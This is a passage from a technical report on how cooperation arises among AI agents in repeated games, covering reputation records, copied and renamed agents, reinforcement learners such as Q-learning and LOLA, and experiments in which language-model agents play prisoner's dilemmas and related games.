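Recognising partners helps only a little by itself. Agents could play grim trigger separately with each partner, but in a population of a thousand, a given pair meets only once in about a thousand rounds, so δ has to be at least 0.999. Wolitzky reports that if agents are less patient than this, permanent defectors again destroy cooperation in large populations, even if everyone also sees the latest actions of a fixed number of others. Gossip can restore cooperation, because if partners tell each other what they think of every other member before they play, the information each agent receives grows with the population.

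Shared records can also sustain cooperation, and software can keep them easily. Kandori also proved a folk theorem for communities whose members carry labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that others update by fixed rules. But the result depends on what the record contains. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) analyses a rule under which agents forgive a fixed number of recorded defections and then stop cooperating with the offender. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector, both as multiples of what each player gains when both cooperate rather than both defect. The paper shows that, with long-lived players and rare mistakes, the rule can sustain cooperation between pairs only if g is below l/(1 + l). In the prisoner's dilemma used as this report's running example, g and l are both 1, so the rule fails.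 One difficulty is that such records count a justified punishment as another defection.

*Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies populations in which records show only whether a member's past joint projects succeeded. A project succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate, and never otherwise. The paper considers equilibria in which two partners never both defect when mutual cooperation would also be an equilibrium and would suit both better. If g is 0.25, at most 98% of players can be cooperators at p = 0.95, and at most 81% at p = 0.7. Below p = 0.64, cooperation disappears. In the running game, where g is 1, any chance of accidental failure rules out cooperation. Fixed partnerships lose less to such accidents, because a failure in one partnership doesn't spread to innocent outsiders. For AI agents, this favours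 fixed partners where the temptation to cheat is large, unless the logs also show who caused a failure. Experiments with reputation address whether language models would use such records sensibly.

### Copied, renamed and reset agents

All these penalties require others to recognise an agent they have dealt with or heard about. People on online marketplaces can already leave and return under a new name, and Wolitzky notes that this limits any punishment, because nobody can end up worse off than a newcomer. The usual remedy is to make newcomers accept an initial loss, known as dues. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, a newcomer might have to cooperate once with an established member who defects. The newcomer loses 2 in that round, so an agent that gains 1 by defecting and then renames itself ends up worse off as long as δ is above 1/2.

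Honest newcomers pay the same dues. This matters little to a seller who stays for years, but it matters a lot for software that its operator launches anew for every task, because such an agent would always be a newcomer. One solution is to attach the record to the company or person running the agent, who is harder to replace than an account.

When agents can be copied, a platform has to decide whether to keep a record for each copy, each model or each operator. If it excludes each copy after its third recorded defection, an operator with a hundred copies can defect two hundred times without losing any of them, while an operator with one agent can defect only twice. A single record for the whole model prevents this, but it also punishes every other customer who uses the model, which brings back some of the weakness of group-wide punishment. A record for each operator seems better, provided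 the platform can tell which agents belong to the same operator. Copying does help with monitoring, because the behaviour of one copy is evidence about how the others will behave.

An agent that is reset forgets what others did to it, so it can't carry out a threat to punish them unless it can consult an outside record. Renaming an agent causes a different problem, because others can no longer connect it to what it did before. A platform that keeps a permanent record for each operator would help with both problems, but it would have to decide who may see the records and how to correct mistakes in them.

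### When a few models guide everyone

The results so far count each agent as a player. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the AI models as the players. In this theory, a few models (or other providers of guidance) each instruct a large population of clients, who may be people or software agents. The clients meet at random to play a game, and don't know which model guides their opponents. Each model tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients. A present-day example is online advertising, where one bidding platform may act for several advertisers competing for the same space.

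In a single round, this arrangement can change the equilibrium only if some model advises clients in more than one role. If one model advised all the buyers in a market and another advised all the sellers, the outcomes would be the same as in the original game. But a model that advises both sides of many transactions will often play against itself.

Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which all payoffs are zero or negative:

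| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −2, −2 | −5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −5 | −4, −4 |

Model A guides 90% of the clients in each role and model B guides the other 10%. In the only equilibrium, A tells all its clients to cooperate and B tells all its clients to defect. The average payoffs are:

- A's clients: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3
- B's clients: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4

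A's clients would average −4 if it told them all to defect, and −2.7 if it told those in one role to cooperate and those in the other to defect. So A does best by telling them all to cooperate, even though B exploits this. B's clients would average −2 if B cooperated too, but they do better when it defects because they mostly meet A's clients. Both groups do better than they would if every client chose independently, since all would then defect and get −4.

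This cooperation comes from a single decision-maker counting the payoffs on both sides, not from repetition, and it doesn't require A's clients to care about one another. It also differs from cooperation between copies that each decide for themselves, where each copy has to consider what its own choice implies about the others.

A large share can sometimes be an advantage. In a three-player game that rewards those who choose the majority action, the model with the larger share gets a higher average payoff than its one rival. Shaki and colleagues also construct a game with ten roles in which any action chosen by exactly four players earns a prize. A model guiding four roles averages 12.25 per client, one guiding five averages 9.998, and one guiding a single role gets nothing.

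When the game repeats, the models can react to what their clients saw in earlier rounds, and a folk theorem applies. If δ is high enough, the models can get as close as desired to any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs by playing an approximate equilibrium, in which no model can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The value of ε can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

The hard part of the proof is working out which model cheated. Clients' reports show how many people in each role took each action, but not which model guided them. In one example, investigators question a planner, a burglar and a driver about a heist, and each names one of the other two. If each is named once, all go free and get 0. If two name the third, they get 1 each and the third gets −2.1. Three models each guide 80% of the people in one role and 10% in each of the other two. They can agree on a cycle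 of blame in which everyone goes free, but each has a reason to cheat by redirecting some of its clients. If 1% too many burglars name the planner, any of the three models could be responsible, because each guides some of the burglars.

The strategies review one model at a time. Suppose the model under review guides 10% of the burglars. At random times that the others can't predict, it runs a test by giving all its clients in one role the same unusual instruction, which can change the actions of at most 10% of the burglars. If another model cheats in the same round and changes the actions of a further 1%, the total is more than the reviewed model could have caused alone, so the others clear the reviewed model and move on to the next. If the reviewed model is the one cheating, irregular rounds become too frequent for random tests to explain, and the others punish it for a set number of rounds.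 It can still hide a little cheating among its tests, so the equilibrium is only approximate.

For populations of AI agents, the theorem suggests that the number of models may matter more than the number of agents. This difference is important because the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on so few families of models. But the theorem also requires the provider, or the model itself, to choose instructions with all its clients in mind, and Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically optimise current systems to help each user individually. They present their results as a possible future development.

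They also assume that clients obey, citing evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgement and noting that some clients will be software with little ability to reason independently. In the prisoner's dilemma above, though, a single client of A who disobeyed and defected would average −0.4 instead of −2.3. Switching to B would bring the same improvement, but they assume that clients can't switch. If enough clients switched to reduce A's share from 90% to 70%, A would still do best by cooperating and B by defecting, but A's clients would average −2.9 and B's −1.2. The average over all clients would fall from −2.11 to −2.39.

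## Do agents that learn by trial and error find cooperation?

Agents that learn by trial and error sometimes learn to cooperate, but this depends heavily on how they learn and with whom. Simple learners that treat each other as part of a fixed environment often end up defecting, even in games where the folk theorem allows cooperation. Learners that take into account that the other agent is also learning cooperate more reliably, although the methods that work best so far also need the right mix of training partners.

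### How a Q-learner plays

A reinforcement learner tries actions and comes to prefer those that led to high payoffs. Q-learning, one of the simplest versions, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted payoff from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round, the agent updates the entry for the action it took:

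new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one round moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with some probability it explores by choosing at random.

The situation s contains everything the agent remembers. An agent that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma distinguishes four situations, so its table has eight entries, which is enough for tit-for-tat. An agent without memory has only two entries, one per action, and can't respond to a defection. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, found that most learning algorithms for repeated games settled on behaviour that ignores the history of play. Such algorithms miss every equilibrium that relies on threats.

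Another difficulty is that the agent's partner is learning too. An estimate formed while the partner was cooperating is out of date once the partner starts to defect, and the agent's own actions help cause that change.

Both problems show up when two agents without memory play the running prisoner's dilemma. Let α be 1/2 and δ be 0. With only one situation, the term for the future is the same whichever action the agent took, so ignoring the future doesn't cause the result. Both agents start with estimates of 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting, so both would cooperate, but in round 1 the first agent explores and defects.

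| Round | Actions (first, second) | First agent's estimates: cooperate, defect | Second agent's estimates: cooperate, defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2, 1.5 | 2, 1.5 |
| 1 | defect, cooperate | 2, 2.25 | 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | defect, defect | 2, 1.63 | 1, 1.25 |
| 3 | cooperate, defect | 1, 1.63 | 1, 2.13 |
| 4 | defect, defect | 1, 1.31 | 1, 1.56 |
| 5 | defect, defect | 1, 1.16 | 1, 1.28 |

The first agent gets 3 in round 1, which raises its estimate for defecting to (1.5 + 3)/2 = 2.25. The second agent gets 0 and stops cooperating. In round 3 the first agent returns to cooperation, relying on an estimate from before its partner stopped cooperating, and also gets 0. From then on both defect. Their estimates for defecting fall towards 1 but stay above it. If either agent cooperates alone, it gets another 0, which lowers its estimate for cooperating to 0.5.

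They can still escape by accident. If both explore cooperation in the same round, that estimate rises to (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, so both cooperate again until further random defections undo it. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) reports similar cycles. In its simulations, Q-learners without memory settled on defection only when the gain from joint cooperation was small, and spent much of their time cooperating when it was larger. This cooperation differs from the folk theorem's because neither agent can retaliate, and an agent that always defected would earn more against a cooperating partner.

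### Dilemmas in simulated worlds

In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying how the agents explored and how they stored their estimates. Foerster, Chen and colleagues found in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) that agents learning independently fail to cooperate, and they cite the 1996 study as consistent with this result.

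Outside a payoff table, agents also have to learn how to cooperate or defect. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained Q-learners in two simulated worlds, using a neural network instead of a table of values. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent for a while, which earns the shooter nothing directly but leaves it alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents in Wolfpack hunted together more often when the group bonus was larger.

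Agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, firing the beam takes time now but brings extra apples later, so more patient agents have more reason to defect. In the folk theorem, patience makes cooperation possible because players can punish past defection. These agents acted on their current view alone, which left little scope for such punishment.

Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, because hitting a moving rival in Gathering is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together in Wolfpack is harder than hunting alone. More capable learners may therefore cooperate more or less, depending on whether cooperation or defection takes more skill.

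### Q-learners compared with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector got 50, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. For people, δ was the probability of another round.

In each of the twelve combinations, 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory trained until neither strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, up to a limit of a billion rounds. Kasberger and colleagues then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. The human figures come from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent, with the human rate first.

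| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.4 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People and Q-learners both generally cooperated more as R and δ rose. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) also found that the two groups cooperate under very similar conditions. But people cooperated more in all twelve cases, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

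The folk theorem doesn't explain the gap. For grim trigger to sustain cooperation, δ must be at least (50 − R)/25, which is 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three rewards. Cooperation is therefore possible in every case except the top left, yet the Q-learners almost never cooperated in four of the others.

Risk is part of the explanation. If a player must choose between grim trigger and permanent defection without knowing the other's choice, then at δ = 0.75 and R = 32, grim trigger is better only if the other is at least 81% likely to choose it too. At R = 40, the threshold falls to 27%. People responded to this difference, and their cooperation rose from 19% to 60%, while the Q-learners' stayed near zero. One likely reason is that Q-learners begin by acting almost at random. Against a random partner at R = 40, defecting yields 37.5 on average and cooperating yields 26, so defection looks better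 before either agent has learned to reciprocate.

The two groups also cooperated in different ways. When δ was at least 0.9 and R at least 40, strategies from the tit-for-tat and grim trigger families accounted for 83% to 95% of human play. Q-learners in this experiment never learned grim trigger. They often learned one of two strategies that people rarely or never used:

- Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round. After one accidental defection, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation.
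- Win-shift-lose-shift cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round, so two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

At δ = 0.9 and R = 48, 56% of the Q-learners played win-shift-lose-shift, 15% win-stay-lose-shift and 8% tit-for-tat. At δ = 0.95 the share playing win-shift-lose-shift rose to 64%, which is why cooperation fell from 66% to 60%.

At R = 48, two win-shift-lose-shift players average 36.5 each, while steady cooperation would give them 48 each. The strategy is also easy to exploit, since a player who always defects against it averages 37.5 while it averages 18.5. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that it arises when two agents are stuck in mutual defection. Each agent's estimated value of defecting falls until cooperating looks better, and if both switch at about the same time, the reward R reinforces the switch. Neither agent then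 explores enough to learn that defecting at that point would give a higher payoff.

The main comparison gives the Q-learners an advantage, because each trained with a single partner while the people changed partners between games. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched Q-learners within groups of ten, as in the human experiments, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger.

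People also learn much faster. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), which tested 25 algorithms on a wide range of two-player games, notes that many machine-learning algorithms need thousands of rounds to start cooperating, if they ever do. But one algorithm, S++, tended to cooperate within relatively few rounds. Some AI agents also respond little to the stakes. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the Kasberger study included two GPT-3.5 agents, whose high cooperation rates hardly changed with δ or R.

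### Learning that allows for the other's learning

The learners so far treat the other agent's behaviour as given. Foerster and colleagues changed this with a method called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Suppose each agent's strategy depends on one adjustable number, θ₁ for the first agent and θ₂ for the second, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted payoffs. A naive learner moves θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁ while θ₂ stays fixed:

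change in θ₁ = step size × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

A LOLA learner assumes that the other agent is about to make a naive update of its own, with step size η, and adds a term for its influence on that update:

change in θ₁ = step size × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The first factor in the new term is how much the other's strategy affects the agent's payoff. The second is how much the agent's strategy changes the direction in which the other learns.

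To see why this favours reciprocity, suppose an agent's probability of cooperating is higher by r after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2r, worth 2δr today. The partner therefore learns to cooperate if 2δr is above 1. A naive agent ignores its effect on what the partner learns, but LOLA's extra term raises r, moving the agent towards tit-for-tat. In a single round the term is zero, because the agent can't make its action depend on the partner's.

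Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with δ = 0.96 and the running payoffs minus 3. With the 3 added back, two naive learners averaged 1.02 per round and two LOLA learners averaged 1.94, close to the 2 of full cooperation. The LOLA learners' play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. A separate set of runs mixed the two methods:

| | Other is naive | Other uses LOLA |
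|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

LOLA does better than naive learning in both columns, and both agents do best when both use it. So the choice between these two learning methods isn't itself a dilemma, and a self-interested developer would choose LOLA, which leads to cooperation. A more elaborate version that modeled its partner as a LOLA learner earned only 1.83 against one, although Foerster and colleagues did not test every way of exploiting LOLA.

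Another experiment used a game in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when LOLA learners had to estimate the other agent's strategy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters directly. Agents from rival companies could rarely read each other's parameters.

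LOLA also assumes that its partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) points out that this assumption is false whenever both agents use LOLA.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which the agent no longer needs to see its partner's parameters or know its learning rule. The agent plays a long series of games while its partner keeps learning, and it remembers all of them. Its update credits each action with payoffs from later games as well as the current one. For example, if the partner learns from batches of 100 parallel games, one action changes the partner's next update only slightly, but that change affects all 100 games in the next batch. The method therefore counts the later payoffs from the whole batch. Agents trained with an earlier method, which gave too much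 weight to the current game, ended up defecting.

Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. They cooperated often enough to make cooperation the partner's best choice, and defected often enough to take the larger share of the payoff. When two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating. But this happened only if the training pool also contained naive learners. Without them, all the agents defected, because none could observe a partner gradually learning in response to its actions.

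The method also worked in CleanUp-lite, a commons in which apples grow faster if an agent spends time cleaning a river. Agents can temporarily freeze each other with a beam. Compared with agents trained by earlier methods, the learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly, froze each other less and earned more reward.

### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that even a standard update can lead to cooperation if the training partners vary enough. Their agents were neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work this out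 during the game and adapt. This kind of adaptation, known as in-context learning, does not change the network's parameters.

Two algorithms led to cooperation in this pool. One was a standard method that simply raises the agent's own expected payoff. The other was a new method that trained a network to predict the course of the game and favoured actions with higher predicted payoffs. With either algorithm, the agents defected if they trained only with another learner or were told at the start which partner they faced.

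Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to adapt within a game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two extortionate agents were trained together, they moved towards cooperation. This last stage was unstable with the standard algorithm, and some runs fell back into mutual defection.

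Weis and colleagues fixed the game at 100 rounds because their small networks treat that length much like an endless game. A more capable learner might discover that defecting near the end earns more reward, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

### Which outcome learning selects

The folk theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium patient players will reach. Learning leads to a particular outcome, but design choices outside the payoff table can change it. The next table shows Q-learners' cooperation rates from Kasberger and colleagues at R = 40, where both discount factors are far above the 0.40 that grim trigger requires. "Exploration" is the expected number of times an agent tries each entry in its Q-table through random choice alone.

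| Memory | Exploration | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 20 | 39% | 55% |
| 1 round | 1,000 | 20% | 85% |
| 2 rounds | 20 | 42% | 45% |
| 2 rounds | 1,000 | 17% | 97% |
| 3 rounds | 20 | 21% | 41% |
| 3 rounds | 1,000 | 18% | 91% |

More exploration reduced cooperation at δ = 0.90 and greatly increased it at δ = 0.95, where it brought the Q-learners above the human rate of 83%. Longer memory had no consistent effect. The learning rate mattered mainly at the lowest value tested, 0.05. For δ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, about 70% of agents with one round of memory always defected at that rate, compared with about 20% at higher rates.

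Learning can also end in strategies that are not an equilibrium. Two win-shift-lose-shift agents, for example, are not in equilibrium, since either could gain by defecting when the other cooperates. They keep their strategies only because they have stopped exploring. If developers deploy them among agents that are still learning, one of those agents could learn to exploit them. Cooperation between two agents in training is therefore weak evidence about how they will behave with other partners.

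## Do language-model agents cooperate when the game repeats?

Language-model agents usually cooperate much more when a game repeats than when they play it once. But few seem to use the discount factor to work out whether cooperation is in their interest. Some models use the same strategy no matter how likely another round is, and in one experiment four of five models cooperated even in a round they knew was the last. Changing the layout of a prompt can also make a cooperative agent defect. The agents seem to be following habits of reciprocity more than reasoning consistently about equilibrium, although few experiments have used discount factors low enough to distinguish the two.

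### Telling reasoning from habit

An agent may cooperate because it has worked out that defecting would lose it more later than it would gain now. Or it may be following a habit learned from human text in training, such as returning favours. Either can produce tit-for-tat, so watching two agents cooperate doesn't show why they do.

One test is to vary the discount factor δ. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that many of these experiments use, grim trigger sustains cooperation only if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Below that threshold, no equilibrium supports steady mutual cooperation, although players can still take turns exploiting each other if δ is at least 1/4. Above it, agents may cooperate steadily or always defect, since both are equilibria. It would therefore be informative if steady cooperation broke down when δ fell from 0.6 to 0.4, but not if the cooperation rate stayed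 constant between 0.7 and 0.9.

People pass a rough version of this test. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, ended laboratory games at random and found that the effect of future play on cooperation closely follows the theory. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation falls to low levels as players gain experience if no equilibrium supports it. The theory predicts behavior less well when an equilibrium does support cooperation, since an earlier version of that paper reports that even experienced players often fail to cooperate in such games.

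A model that copied people faithfully would therefore also respond to δ, so a model's response to δ doesn't show whether it is reasoning or imitating. A model that cooperates steadily on both sides of the threshold is not reasoning about the game or imitating people very well.

### Do models respond to δ?

The early studies provide more evidence about forgiveness than about δ. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play two-player games with each other, with simple strategies and with people. GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after the other player defected once, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Anwar and Georgalos cite the study as evidence that GPT-4 ignores the continuation probability, but this evidence is weak because the games were finitely repeated.

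Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, tested three older models against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and seldom retaliated against opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was mostly uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. Because these opponents don't react to what the model does, defecting in every round scores highest against them, whatever δ is. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore lost points by forgiving defections, and Llama 3 lost points by cooperating with opponents that would have cooperated anyway.

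Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, rather than having it play whole games. They used the answers to work out each model's strategy and check whether it forms an equilibrium with a copy of itself. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they labelled the actions L and R to avoid the usual vocabulary. In one set of trials, they also told the models the probability that the game would end after each round, which corresponded to a δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5.

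| Model | Strategy as δ fell from 0.99 to 0.5 | Equilibrium with a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver throughout | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grim trigger throughout | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Between grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift, with no clear trend | Yes, except at 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation | No |
| GPT-5 | Cooperated less after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection | No |

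Forgiver is a strategy that defects only in the round after the other player has exploited it. A player that always defects against Forgiver gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, for a discounted average of (5 + δ)/(1 + δ), which is more than the 3 from steady cooperation for any δ below 1. At δ = 0.5, the defector averages about 3.67 and Forgiver only 0.33. Claude's insensitivity to δ is therefore hard to explain as equilibrium reasoning.

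Llama had no reason to change its strategy as δ varied, because grim trigger is an equilibrium at every δ in the experiment, including 0.5, which is exactly the threshold. Gemini and GPT-5 responded to δ in the expected direction but didn't arrive at equilibrium strategies. The prompt also asked for a single letter without explanation, which gave models that don't reason before answering little opportunity to calculate. The two models that adapted most sensibly are both reasoning models.

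One study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), used a much lower δ. It ran tournaments in which the chance of a game ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. At 75%, where δ is 0.25, Gemini defected unconditionally. When the chance rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini became less forgiving, but OpenAI's models became more forgiving.

Models may respond more readily to payoffs than to probabilities. In another set of trials by Pal and colleagues, each player received 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 10 + x and a lone cooperator received 0. With these payoffs, cooperation requires a δ of at least x/10. As x rose, GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards permanent defection, while Gemini and GPT-4o switched from win-stay-lose-shift to versions of grim trigger. Claude still played Forgiver at x = 9.

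A third possibility is that models have learned about these games from the research literature as well as from everyday human behaviour. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, where the models did about as well as the best strategies. They were slow to defect first, quick to retaliate and willing to forgive, much like the strategies that did well in Axelrod's tournaments. To avoid familiar strategies, Pal and colleagues also asked models to base their decisions on the last two rounds, a much less studied case. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced cooperative equilibria, but Gemini and Llama did not.

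### When the last round is known

An agent doesn't need to predict what the other player will do to see that defecting has a higher payoff in a round it knows is the last, so if it still cooperates, habit is the more likely explanation.

Pal and colleagues had the five models play ten-round games with each other and with copies of themselves. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. If told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, while the others still cooperated in every round. Full backward induction would have required GPT-5 to defect earlier, but waiting was sensible against partners that reciprocated until the end.

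Cooperation in the last round is consistent with equilibrium reasoning if the agents can't tell that it is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated at rates between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15, which was always the last. The prompt included the current round number but not when the game would end, so an agent that thought another round was likely enough could cooperate in equilibrium.

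### Repetition compared with other mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with other cooperation mechanisms, additions to a game that can make cooperation pay. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. These six played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the trust game and the four-price traveller's dilemma. They played in all combinations, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The mechanisms worked as follows:

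- In repetition, the same players stay together. They see the last three rounds, and the prompt gives an 80% chance of another round.
- In reputation, players meet new partners each round and see those partners' recent records. A second version adds the records of the partners' own past partners.
- In mediation, each agent proposes a mediator and the agents vote. Each then decides whether to let the winning mediator act for it.
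- In contracts, the agents propose and vote on payments that depend on what each player does. The winning contract takes effect if all of them accept it.

The table gives average payoffs on the scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The columns for single games show the reported payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
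|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

These differences are surprising because a single theorem covers nearly all the mechanisms. Suppose that a game has a Nash equilibrium, and that some other combination of actions would give every player more. Then each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players get those higher payoffs, as long as δ is high enough in the cases of repetition and reputation. The proofs all resemble grim trigger:

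- With repetition, any departure from the better actions sends everyone back to the original equilibrium for good.
- With reputation, a player becomes "bad" by failing to cooperate with partners who are all "good", and others then refuse to cooperate with it. Defecting against a bad partner doesn't harm a good player's label.
- The mediator plays the better actions if everyone delegates. Otherwise it plays the original equilibrium for those who did.
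- Under the contract, anyone who plays the better action collects a large payment from each of the others. The payments cancel out if everyone complies.

The guarantees aren't quite equal. If players see only their partners' own records, or only the last few rounds, the proof guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, whose threats may not be credible. Both limits applied to parts of the experiment. But this difference can't explain the ranking, because the extended records, which the stronger proof requires, led to less cooperation than the simple ones.

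### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Like the folk theorem, this theorem allows universal defection as another equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate. The mechanisms differ in how much an agent has to assume about the others. Once everyone has accepted a good contract, cooperating gives an agent a higher payoff than defecting, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to a good mediator is also safe, because the mediator defects on the agent's behalf if the other player refuses to delegate. With repetition, opening with cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner will reciprocate. Reputation also requires future strangers to read the agent's record and respond to it correctly.

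The models' behaviour fits this explanation. Under reputation, their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the others in an unusually high 58% of decisions. In the first round, before anyone had a record, most models other than Gemini undercut in the traveller's dilemma and kept their unit in the public goods game 50% to 100% of the time. Models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. This partly reflects timing, since only first-round partners lack a history, but it is not what we would expect if models habitually rewarded good behaviour.

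Voting also helps, because one agent can solve the problem for everyone by designing a good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case and better in some. Repetition gives no single agent a way to do this. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma even when they would meet the same partners again.

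Contracts have drawbacks that don't show in the average. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Both figures varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They also tried a stag hunt, a coordination game in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too. Contracts were the only mechanism that didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen in that game, perhaps because they were too complicated for weaker models.

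Even when the models cooperated, their explanations were mostly about their own payoffs and equilibrium play. They mentioned reciprocity only occasionally when the game repeated, and never in the reputation version. This is some evidence that the models were reasoning rather than acting out of habit, but they had been instructed to pursue their own points, and a written explanation doesn't necessarily describe how a model reached its decision.

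Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma, with these average payoffs on the same scale:

| δ | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record | Reputation, extended record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

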